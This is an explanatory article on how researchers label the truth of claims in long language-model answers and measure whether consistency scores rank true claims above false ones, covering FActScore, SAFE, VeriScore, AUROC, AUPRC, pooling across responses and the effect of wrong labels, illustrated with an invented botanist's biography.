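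- **A true claim missing from the source.** Marrane published a flora, but her encyclopedia article doesn't mention it.
- **A disputed claim.** Two reliable sources give different years of birth for her.
- **A vague claim.** A response states that Marrane was active in botanical circles.
- **An outdated claim.** Bouchard and colleagues' splitting prompt describes Michael Collins as a retired astronaut, which was true until he died in 2021.

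Manakul and colleagues had people grade GPT-3's sentences as "accurate", "minor inaccurate" (on topic but partly wrong) or "major inaccurate" (entirely invented and unrelated to the topic). For most of their tests, they counted both inaccurate grades as false.

Two annotators labelled 201 of the 1,908 sentences, which allowed Manakul and colleagues to measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

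Here $A$ is the share of sentences that both annotators labelled the same way, and $C$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.595 with three grades and 0.748 with two.

If both annotators used the grades in the same proportions as the whole dataset, these values correspond to agreement on about 73% of sentences with three grades and about 90% with two. Most disagreements were therefore about how wrong a sentence was, and merging the inaccurate grades removes those disagreements.

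When two annotators disagreed about a sentence, Manakul and colleagues used the worse grade. This can't have moved more than about 20 sentences into the false class, because two annotators graded only 201 sentences and disagreed on 10% of them. One annotator graded each of the other 1,707 sentences.

The definitions of the three grades include no rule for the four difficult kinds of claim. A careful annotator might confirm Marrane's flora in a library catalogue, while another might give up and mark the sentence inaccurate. Annotators must also decide for themselves how to grade a disputed year of birth, and whether to judge "retired" as of today or as of the date of the model's training text.

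Having several people label each claim helps only with disagreements that come from carelessness or chance. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access label each of 786 facts from biographies, then took the majority verdict. Agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators. If a fact appears only in a source that none of the three finds, the majority verdict will still be wrong.

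### Comparison with one Wikipedia article

Min and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by changing the question. FActScore labels a claim by whether a chosen source supports it, without trying to decide whether it is true everywhere. For a response $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

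The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these assumptions reasonably well.

In the original study, one group of freelancers corrected a list of claims that a language model had drafted from each biography. Another group checked the claims against English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled each claim in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, a model with web search.

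The irrelevant label includes claims that depend on an earlier error. If a biography wrongly says Marrane ran the garden in Antwerp and then describes its greenhouses, the description might be accurate but would still give no information about her. About 14% of InstructGPT's claims were irrelevant, either for this reason or because they had nothing to do with the prompt.

"Not supported" covers much more than "false". Min and colleagues looked closely at 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and sorted them by cause:

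| Reason for the label | Claims (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 |
| Wikipedia would probably mention the fact if it were true, but doesn't | 7 |
| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and partly wrong | 1 |

Wikipedia directly contradicted fewer than half of the claims. Seven were labelled on the basis that Wikipedia didn't mention them, which is reasonable evidence against a leading film role but weak evidence against a minor one. The annotators' mistakes typically involved true facts missing from the subject's own page. One of these facts was on the Wikipedia page for the newspaper where the person had worked. PerplexityAI copied much of its text from search results, so the mix of cases may be different for models that answer from memory.

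A true claim missing from the Wikipedia article gets the same label as an invented one. A vague claim usually gets that label too, unless the article contains a similarly vague statement. For a disputed claim, the label depends on which version the article gives, and Min and colleagues advise against using FActScore where sources often conflict. If researchers use a copy of Wikipedia that predates a change, they label the outdated claim true and the updated one false.

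To measure how much the choice of source matters, Amatya and colleagues took claims that Llama-3.1-8B and models trained from it had made in biographies, and checked each one against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The original Llama model's measured precision was 35% with web search and 14% with Wikipedia. Two of the retrained models ranked below the original with web search but above it with Wikipedia. Some of the drop in precision may have occurred because the search within each article retrieved passages of only 25 words and could have missed evidence elsewhere on the page.

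#### An accurate average can hide wrong labels

Paying people to check thousands of biographies is expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of FActScore. For each claim, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to label the claim true or false using those passages. The researchers report that the automatic score can come within 2 percentage points of the human one.

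That figure describes the average over many biographies, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. For ChatGPT's biographies, the human score was 58.3%. The closest automatic version, which combined a small Llama model with a second test based on word probabilities, gave 58.7%. ChatGPT as the judge gave 65.1%, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, but it labelled individual claims more accurately than the Llama version did.

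A test of consistency scores compares each claim's score with its label, so the individual labels need to be accurate. A grader validated only on average precision may therefore be a poor choice.

### Labels from web search

Checking claims against web search results instead of a single article reduces the number of true claims rejected because the article omits them. In SAFE, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, a language model rewrites each claim from the split response to make sense alone and removes claims it considers irrelevant. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and repeats this five times by default before giving a verdict. Checking one response costs $0.49 and takes about 28 minutes without parallel processing.

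For example, SAFE can find the director of *The Devil's Advocate* on the film's page, although Flaherty's page doesn't mention him. SAFE still labels a true fact unsupported if its searches miss it.

VeriScore is simpler. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a language model extracts verifiable claims, the software uses each claim as a search engine query, and a model decides whether the results support it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) prefers VeriScore to the older methods because it covers more topics than Wikipedia and selects claims that can sensibly be checked.

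The selection step is meant to keep vague and subjective statements out of the test, but it is imperfect. Amatya and colleagues audited a sample of 300 of VeriScore's claims, and both annotators judged that 24 were not claims. In other output, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and labelled them supported. It also labelled two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader as separate supported claims. General statements can pass easily too. For example, the statement that garden designers consider the climate is well supported, but it gives no information about the designer in the prompt.

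Under this audit's rules, annotators answered that they could not judge a claim when the evidence conflicted, covered only part of the claim, was too vague to settle it, or was about another person with the same name. VeriScore has no separate label for uncertainty, so Amatya and colleagues counted all these claims as unsupported when comparing the annotators' answers with VeriScore, which put disputed claims in the same class as false ones.

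The labels given to outdated claims may be less predictable when the claims are checked by web search than when they are checked against a fixed article. A search can return both an old page that supports the claim and a newer one that contradicts it, and the mix can change between the original study and an attempt to reproduce it.

### A grader model with a reference text

Bouchard and colleagues use Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade each claim by FActScore's rule, based on the text of the subject's Wikipedia article. They tell it to answer "Yes" only when the article directly supports the claim, and "No" if the article contradicts the claim, does not contain the information, or supports only a weaker statement. They also tell it to judge conservatively in general.

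Under these rules, a grader that follows its instructions always mislabels a true claim that is missing from the article. It labels a vague claim false unless the article states it, and it has no way to mark a claim as disputed. The labels for outdated claims depend on when the researchers downloaded the article. For their science and geography questions, Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category. This should reduce the number of missing facts, but it also means the results may not apply to obscure subjects, about which models probably make more mistakes.

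Gemini-2.5-Flash, which did the labelling, was also one of the models being tested, so it might have marked its own claims correct too often. To check this, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel a sample of 400 claims and 400 sentences for each of four models. Gemini had marked half of them correct.

| Model that wrote the text | Agreement on claims | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.8% | 81.5% |
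| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3% | 85.0% |

Agreement was about the same whether Gemini-2.5-Flash was grading its own claims or GPT-4o's, so there is little sign that it favoured its own. Agreement was lower for sentences (kappa 0.63 to 0.70) than for claims (0.78 to 0.84). Sentences that mix true and false details are also harder to grade, because the grader has to find the one false detail among several true ones.

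GPT-4o was usually the stricter grader. It marked 39.7% of GPT-4o-mini's sentences correct, while Gemini marked 50% correct. With the 85% agreement, this implies that GPT-4o marked incorrect about a quarter of the sentences Gemini had marked correct, but marked correct only about 5% of those Gemini had marked incorrect.

High agreement between two graders does not mean that their labels are correct. If they disagree on 8% of claims, at least one of them is wrong on each of those claims, so their average error rate is at least 4%. The disagreement rate does not set an upper limit on their errors, because both graders read the same article under the same rules and can make the same mistakes. If the article omits Marrane's flora, both should reject a claim about it even if it is true, and the comparison will count this as agreement.

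### How automatic labels compare with people's

Two recent audits compared automatic labels with human ones, claim by claim. Zhao and colleagues tested FActScore, SAFE and their own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore, both with web results and with Wikipedia passages.

| Labelling procedure | Audit | Claims compared | Agreement with people |
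|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Zhao and colleagues | 786 | 70% |
| SAFE | Zhao and colleagues | 786 | 84% |
| Wikipedia, then one search | Zhao and colleagues | 786 | 89% |
| VeriScore | Amatya and colleagues | 203 | 84% |
| VeriScore's verifier with Wikipedia passages | Amatya and colleagues | 142 | 78% |

The percentages from the two audits measure different things. Zhao and colleagues' annotators could search anywhere, so a true fact missing from Wikipedia counted against FActScore. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of FActScore's low agreement to such facts. Amatya and colleagues' annotators could use only the search results or passages they were given. Their audit therefore measures how well VeriScore judges claims against its evidence, and can't identify true claims for which the search found nothing.

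Zhao and colleagues' own method ranked first in their comparison, which calls for some caution. The direction of the result is plausible, though, because they often saw SAFE's five searches return duplicates, and they suggest that a Wikipedia page gives more context than the short extracts in search results.

VeriScore's 84% also leaves out the hardest cases, because it covers only claims on which both annotators agreed. They agreed on 78% of claims (kappa 0.50), well below the 88% to 96% in Min and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the audit included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so it contained more borderline cases than an ordinary set of biographies would.

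VeriScore's rejections were wrong far more often than its acceptances. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the evidence supported about a third of the claims it rejected. If these rates held for all of the original Llama model's biographies, about 57% of the claims would be supported, not the measured 35%. That estimate is rough because the rates come from a small, deliberately balanced sample.

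Graders of shorter answers can also be too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared several graders with human labels on 384 answers to open-ended questions. The language-model judges rejected 16% to 20% of the correct answers, and two of them accepted only 3% and 7% of the wrong ones. The study's new grading method rejected 8% of the correct answers and accepted 7% of the wrong ones, so at least some of this strictness is avoidable.

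Not all graders are strict, as the ChatGPT judge in Min and colleagues' study shows. Researchers therefore have to check each grader separately, and check the claims it accepts separately from those it rejects. Roughly one in three claims that VeriScore labels false have support in the evidence, and a consistency score that correctly ranks such a claim highly will look wrong.

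## Measuring whether true claims outrank false ones

Once every claim has a consistency score and a truth label, researchers use a single number to summarize how well the scores match the labels. They can choose from several measures, and a consistency score can do well on one but be useless on another.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand without the curve. Draw one true claim, $s^+$, and one false claim, $s^-$, at random from the test. AUROC is the probability that the true claim has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

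$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(c(s^+) > c(s^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(c(s^+) = c(s^-)\bigr)$$

Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a score that puts every true claim above every false one gives 1.

Elsbeth Marrane's biography has four true claims and two false ones, which make eight pairs. With the support shares as scores, the pairs come out like this:

| False claim | Botanist (1.0) | Belgian (1.0) | Taught at Ghent (0.8) | Flora (0.4) | Total |
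|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp garden (1.0) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Died in 1962 (0.2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The total is 5 out of 8, so AUROC is 0.625. The missing 3 all come from the false claim about the garden, which every sample repeats. Without that error, AUROC would be 1.

To draw the curve in AUROC's name, a researcher takes every possible cut-off and plots the share of true claims that score at or above it against the share of false claims that do. The area under the curve equals the probability above, so computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

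AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all or dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged. PageRank values are mostly tiny, yet Bouchard and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.77 for PageRank on Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, close to the 0.79 for entailment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. Agreement between a few samples can take only a few values, and models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. However, even with a good AUROC, a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that a claim has an 80% chance of being true.

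AUROC also does not depend on how common false claims are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 240 false claims and 70 true ones, so 77% of the flags are correct. If only 50 are false, it flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so 30% of the flags are correct. Both cases are the same point on the same ROC curve. As models make fewer errors, a detector with the same AUROC will raise more false alarms for each error it catches.

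### AUPRC and its moving chance level

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) takes the number of errors into account. A researcher first chooses which class to look for, true claims or false ones. Precision is the share of selected claims that belong to that class, and recall is the share of the class that has been selected. The curve plots precision against recall as more claims are selected in order of score.

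*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUPRC alongside AUROC because wrong tokens are rare within a response. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses AUPRC on unbalanced data for much the same reason. This reasoning applies when the rare class is the one being detected.

Selecting claims at random gives a precision equal to the class's share of the data, whatever the recall. That share is therefore the chance level, and it changes with the class. For Marrane's six claims, the usual way of computing the area (adding up the precision at each gain in recall) gives these results:

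| Class sought | Chance level | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| True claims | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Both rows use the same scores and labels. The higher AUPRC is less impressive because it is only 0.05 above chance.

In Manakul and colleagues' data, random guessing would score 73% on false sentences and 27% on true ones. LLaMA's average token probability, which they used as a stand-in for GPT-3's, scored 75.4% on false sentences, barely above chance. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4% on false sentences and 67.1% on true ones, about 20 and 40 points above chance.

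The same problem makes AUPRC misleading for comparing models. Bouchard and colleagues treated true claims as the positive class, and these were the majority for all five models. On biographies, entailment scores had an AUPRC of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o also had a higher chance level, because 79% of its claims were true, compared with 65% of GPT-4o-mini's. AUROC was higher for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.77 against 0.72. Dividing each model's AUPRC gain over chance by the largest gain possible also puts GPT-4o-mini ahead, by about 0.57 to 0.52. This adjustment puts chance at the same level for both models, but AUPRC still isn't fully comparable across datasets, because the shape of the curve also depends on how common true claims are.

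### Deleting claims and ranking whole answers

For users who want to delete doubtful claims, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how quickly errors disappear when claims are deleted in order from lowest score to highest. It divides the improvement over random deletion by the improvement a perfect ordering would give, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means perfect.

With true-or-false labels, PRR adds little to AUROC. If the curve counts the remaining errors as a share of all the original claims, the two are related exactly:

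$$\text{PRR} = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

For Marrane this gives 0.25. Versions that divide by the number of claims remaining do not follow the formula exactly, but the difference seems small in practice. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found PRR and AUROC almost perfectly correlated and focuses on AUROC.

A single point on the deletion curve can be more informative than the ratio. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biography claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 original claims, 72 were true and 28 were false, and the 50 that were kept included about 45 true and 5 false. The filter therefore removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. Even a perfect score would have removed 22 true claims, because there were only 28 false claims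 to fill the 50 deletions.

To test whether scores help identify which whole answers to trust, researchers correlate each answer's average score with the share of its claims labelled true. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same using ranks. Fan and colleagues report Pearson correlation alongside AUROC and AUPRC.

Results for individual claims and whole answers can differ sharply. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on Llama-4's biographies, betweenness had an AUROC of 0.72 for claims but a correlation of −0.34 for whole answers. Answers with higher average betweenness were, if anything, less accurate. This is probably because typical betweenness values depend on the size and shape of each answer's graph, so averages from different graphs are hard to compare. Entailment did well on both, with an AUROC of 0.79 and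 a correlation of 0.70.

A few extreme passages can also produce much of a correlation. In Manakul and colleagues' data, 32 of the 238 passages were entirely invented. A score that separated those passages from the rest, but ordered the rest at random, would still correlate with factuality. It would not help anyone find the errors in a passage that is mostly right.

### Comparing claims within one response

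The same difficulty affects AUROC when researchers pool claims from many responses. Suppose a test has two biographies. One is about a famous person, and its ten claims all score 0.9, of which nine are true. The other is about an obscure person, and its ten claims all score 0.3, of which one is true.

There are 10 true claims and 10 false ones, so 100 pairs:

| True claim from | False claim from | Pairs | Credit |
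|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Obscure | 81 | 81 |
| Famous | Famous | 9 | 4.5 |
| Obscure | Obscure | 9 | 4.5 |
| Obscure | Famous | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but someone reading either biography couldn't use the scores to tell which claims are false, because every claim within that biography has the same score. The within-response AUROC, which compares only claims from the same response, is 0.5 for both.

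Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an almost identical example with two questions and ten answers to each. They then tested whether the problem occurs in practice, using four scores based on token probabilities and five models answering maths and science questions. For every model, all four scores separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, every score was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers.

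Agreement between samples also depends on how hard the question is. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measured difficulty by how often a population of models got a question wrong. A model's answers varied more on harder questions, with moderate correlations whether variation was measured by rewording the question or by semantic entropy. A high pooled AUROC may therefore come partly from recognizing hard subjects.

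Pooling claims across biographies gives this effect a lot of weight. In a test with 500 biographies of similar length and accuracy, only about 1 in 500 true–false pairs comes from a single biography, and the rest combine claims about different people. Bouchard and colleagues report one AUROC for each model and dataset, apparently over all claims pooled, so their 0.79 for entailment doesn't establish how well the score would pick out the errors in one biography.

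Pooled AUROC can also understate how well a method ranks claims within a response. Suppose the true and false claims in one response score 0.9 and 0.7, while those in another score 0.5 and 0.3. The ordering within each response is perfect, but pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the second response's true claims score below the first's false claims. This may have happened with betweenness. Its averages did not indicate which responses were accurate, so its pooled AUROC of 0.72 probably came from differences between claims in the same response.

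Which version matters depends on the use:

- An editor checking one article wants to know which claims to look up first, so within-response AUROC is the relevant measure.
- A program that deletes claims from thousands of answers with one cut-off needs scores that are comparable across answers, which pooled AUROC measures.
- A service deciding which answers to send for human review needs the correlation for whole answers, or an AUROC computed on answers instead of claims.

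#### Averaging over responses

A within-response AUROC is undefined when a response's claims are all true or all false, because there are no true–false pairs to compare. Zhou and colleagues exclude such questions and weight the rest equally. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead groups attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, and weights each group by its number of correct–incorrect pairs. With difficulty controlled in this way, the models' stated confidence still separated correct from incorrect attempts, with an AUROC of 0.74.

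For long answers, the choice of weights matters. A response with 24 true claims and 1 false one has 24 true-false pairs, while one with 13 true and 12 false has 156. Weighting responses equally gives the single false claim in the first response a lot of influence. Weighting by pairs gives more weight to responses that are about half wrong, which are probably not what users of a good model see most often.

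The excluded responses will also become more numerous as models improve, so researchers should report how many responses the average covers.

Papers also differ in what they call these two measures. Amit and colleagues call the pooled version macro-AUROC and the within-response version micro-AUROC, and cite *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) for the terms. Most machine-learning work uses the names the other way round, with "macro" for averaging over separate tasks and "micro" for pooling them. Wang and colleagues describe each prompt as an independent classification task, which suggests that they meant the usual definitions. On one of their datasets, paragraph-length answers to everyday questions, macro-AUROC was 0.87 and micro-AUROC was 0.80. Under the usual definitions, these scores mean that their method worked better within a prompt than across prompts, while under Amit and colleagues'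 definitions they mean that it worked worse.

### Counting prompts instead of claims

A test with 8,000 claims provides much less evidence than 8,000 independent observations would, because claims from one response share a subject and a set of sampled responses. They may also overlap or depend on the same mistake, as the false claims about Rory Byrne did.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If each response has $k$ claims and the correlation between labels in the same response is $\rho$, the variance of a simple average such as accuracy grows by a factor of

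$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Bouchard and colleagues' 500 Llama-4 biographies had 7,972 objective claims, or about 16 each. Assuming $\rho$ is 0.2, the factor would be about 4. The claims would then give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and a confidence interval would be about twice as wide as one that ignored the clustering. The formula isn't exact for AUROC, but clustering usually widens its confidence interval too.

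The bootstrap avoids estimating $\rho$. A researcher draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keeps all of each prompt's claims, and recomputes AUROC. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way after all the scores and labels have been assigned, so it needs no further model output.

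The two-biography test shows why the unit of resampling matters. Resampling its 20 claims individually would usually give an AUROC near 0.90. Resampling the two biographies gives one of each half the time, for an AUROC of 0.90, and two copies of the same biography the other half, for an AUROC of 0.5. Two subjects are far too few for a reliable estimate.

AUROC estimates are also less precise when a test has few true claims or few false ones. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on 200 short trivia questions with two small models, which answered 12 and 5 correctly. The 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. On one model, SelfCheckGPT's classifier version scored 0.72 and a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.84, but the test could not establish which was better. Strong models make few false claims, so a test may have thousands of true claims and only a few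 dozen false ones, perhaps concentrated in a handful of answers.

To compare two scores, researchers should compute both on every resample and report an interval for the difference. Both scores are computed on the same easy and hard subjects, so much of the variation cancels out. Without such an interval, a gap like 0.794 for entailment versus 0.800 for the best graph measure on Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies is too small to rank the methods. Neither the intervals for single scores nor those for differences account for wrong truth labels or random variation in the model's sampled responses.

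### Simple baselines

A test of consistency scores should include baselines that need almost no extra computation, because an AUROC of 0.75 is only impressive if those baselines can't match it.

Amit and colleagues found that models were more accurate near the start of a long output than near the end. A baseline can therefore score claims by position, giving earlier claims higher scores. In Marrane's biography, the four true claims come before the two false ones, so this baseline has an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.625 for consistency. The perfect score is an accident of an invented example with six claims, but real biographies also tend to open with the best-known facts, which are probably the easiest to get right.

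A longer claim has more details that can be wrong or that a sample can fail to support. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) used answer length as an uncertainty score on short questions. Length was competitive when truth labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models did the labelling. A strong result for a length baseline can therefore be a sign of faulty labels.

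Measures of topic popularity, such as the length of a subject's Wikipedia article or its number of page views, give every claim in a response the same score. Their pooled AUROC can therefore be high even though their within-response AUROC is always 0.5. In the two-biography test, labelling one person famous and the other obscure would score 0.90, the same as consistency. This problem should affect Bouchard and colleagues' science and geography questions less, because all the subjects are well documented.

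Asking the model to state its confidence takes far fewer calls than sampling ten long answers. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69, below entailment for every model. But it beat earlier consistency measures in *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested predictions of whether AI agents would succeed at household, app and shopping tasks. Stated confidence averaged 0.77 there, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier consistency measure and 0.81 for the paper's new one.

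*PARALLAX* (2026) examines whether high AUROC values reflect real detection of errors. It treats any result as a possible artefact if it falls within 0.05 of a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. It also shuffles the truth labels 30 times and checks that the average AUROC falls to about 0.5.

A more demanding check for long answers would be to shuffle labels only among claims in the same response. This keeps each response's accuracy the same but breaks any link between its claims' scores and their truth. In the two-biography test, AUROC would stay at 0.90 after every such shuffle, showing that the whole result came from telling the two people apart.

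A baseline that performs as well as consistency may still contain different information, so combining the two could beat either one. Testing this requires fitting a model on some prompts and evaluating it on others, with no prompt on both sides of the split. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) measured the effect of splitting by answer instead, using detectors trained on models' internal states. With ten answers per question and a random quarter of all answers held out, about 94% of questions were on both sides. AUROC rose by as much as 13 percentage points, although the answers and labels were the same.

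## How wrong labels change the measured result

AUROC compares scores with labels, not with the facts, and every labelling procedure gets some labels wrong. These errors can make a consistency score look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the mislabelled claims have unusual scores.

### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose a grader gives each claim the wrong label with probability $p$, whatever the claim's score. Take one claim labelled true and one labelled false, and let $A$ be the AUROC that correct labels would give. There are three possibilities:

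- Both labels are right, with probability $(1-p)^2$. The claim labelled true then has the higher score with probability $A$.
- One label is wrong, with probability $2p(1-p)$. The two claims are then both true or both false, so either is equally likely to score higher.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $p^2$. The claim labelled true is really the false one, and it has the higher score with probability $1-A$.

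Adding these up gives the formula that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = A\,(1-2p) + p$$

With 10% wrong labels, an AUROC of 0.80 is measured as $0.80 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74$. A perfect score would have a measured AUROC of 0.90, while a useless one would stay at 0.5. Amit and colleagues reach the same result by a different method and confirm it in a simulation. They point out that good scores lose the most, so label noise also narrows the gaps between the best methods.

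### When most claims are true

In this derivation, $p$ is the chance that a label is wrong once the label is known. That equals the grader's error rate only if the test has equally many true and false claims, which is unusual for current models. Here is what happens to 1,000 claims, 700 of them true, when a grader gets a random 10% of each kind wrong:

| Label | Actually true | Actually false | Share of labels that are wrong |
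|---|---|---|---|
| True | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| False | 70 | 270 | 20.6% |

A fifth of the claims labelled false are true, simply because there were more true claims to mislabel. Let $a$ be the share of wrong labels among claims labelled true, and $b$ the share among claims labelled false. The same three possibilities now give

$$A(1-a)(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\bigr] + (1-A)\,ab$$

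which simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A - 0.5)$$

Wrong labels multiply the AUROC's distance from chance (0.5) by $1-a-b$. In the example this factor is about 0.75, so an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.72. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, a study of how to train classifiers on faulty labels.

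Labeling errors distort the measured result much more as models improve. If 950 of the 1,000 claims are true, the same grader labels 140 claims false, and 95 of those are true. The measured AUROC is then 0.59 when the true value is 0.80. A researcher who used one grader on an older and a newer model could easily conclude that consistency had stopped predicting errors in the newer one.

Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore was wrong in 3% of its acceptances and 35% of its rejections, which is also enough to noticeably change the measured result. If those errors were unrelated to the consistency scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.69, and even a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.81.

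In principle, a researcher can undo the shrinkage by solving the formula for $A$. This requires estimates of $a$ and $b$, and Menon and colleagues note that the faulty labels alone do not determine them in general. Someone therefore has to check a sample of labels from both classes by hand. The correction also fails if the mislabelled claims have unusual scores.

### Whether the order of methods survives

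Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC under random label errors as "noisy but *unbiased*", which seems to contradict this. An unbiased estimate is normally right on average, but repeating the test here would still give an average of 0.74 instead of 0.80.

Their appendix derives the same pull towards 0.5 and shows that it is equally strong for every method, because $a$ and $b$ depend on the labels and not on the score. If one score has a higher AUROC than another under correct labels, it therefore also has the higher expected AUROC under noisy ones. The only condition is that $a+b$ is below 1, meaning that the labels are better than chance.

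This is reassuring for a researcher who only wants to choose between methods, but less so if the test is small. Two methods that score 0.80 and 0.77 under correct labels should score about 0.69 and 0.67 with VeriScore's error rates. The gap shrinks from 0.03 to less than 0.02, while the random variation between tests doesn't shrink. Any one test also has only one set of labels, and Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that even random errors fall on particular answers, which may favor one method over another.

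### Errors related to the score

A grader may be more likely to mislabel claims with particular scores. In an invented test with 50 true and 50 false claims, 40 of the true claims score above every false claim, and the other 10 score below every false claim. With correct labels, AUROC is 0.80.

If the grader mislabels ten of the 100 claims at random, the expected AUROC is about 0.74. If it instead marks exactly those ten low-scoring true claims as false, every claim labelled true outscores every claim labelled false, and the measured AUROC is 1. Amit and colleagues show that, for balanced data, $e$ wrong labels among $N$ claims can change AUROC by at most $2e/N$. That limit is 0.20 here, which equals the change in the second case.

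Errors like these are a problem even when they are rare, because they don't affect all methods equally. Santilli and colleagues call the cause a mutual bias, meaning that some property of an answer influences both its uncertainty score and whether its label is wrong. They looked for this bias in short question answering, using seven labelling rules, four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. The rules ranged from counting shared words to asking a language model. People also judged 450 of the answers, with four annotators for each.

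They found that answer length influenced both the uncertainty scores and the labels. One of the eight methods multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers are rated more uncertain. Some labelling rules also penalize length. ROUGE-L (F1), for example, is twice the number of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, divided by their combined number of words. Suppose the question is where Elsbeth Marrane taught and the reference answer is "Ghent". The answer "Ghent" gets 1. "Marrane taught in the city of Ghent" gets $2/8 = 0.25$, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the rule labels it wrong. The uncertainty method is then credited with detecting an error, even though the answer is correct.

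This explains why the answer-length baseline did well under the word-overlap and similarity rules. The product of token probabilities, its length-normalized version, and detectors trained on the models' internal states also changed rank sharply from rule to rule. The rankings were steadier under the three rules that agreed best with the human annotators. Two of these rules use a language model to compare the answer with the reference, and the third ignores extra words in the answer.

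Word overlap is rarely used to label claims in long answers, so the length effect may not carry over directly, but the same reasoning applies to any factor that influences both the uncertainty score and the labels. Santilli and colleagues suggest unusual vocabulary as another possible factor of this kind, since rare words could raise a model's uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference, but they did not test it. They also warn against using the same language model to judge answers and to help estimate uncertainty, because it could make the same mistake in both roles.

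### Choosing the labels that suit a method

If the labelling rule affects the ranking, a researcher can improve a method's apparent rank by choosing the rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately for 14 uncertainty measures, again on short answers. For each measure, they searched for the rule and settings that favoured it most, then counted how often it ranked in the top three. They compared this with its results under an average of several language-model judges.

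| Uncertainty measure | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most flattering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (average token improbability) | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
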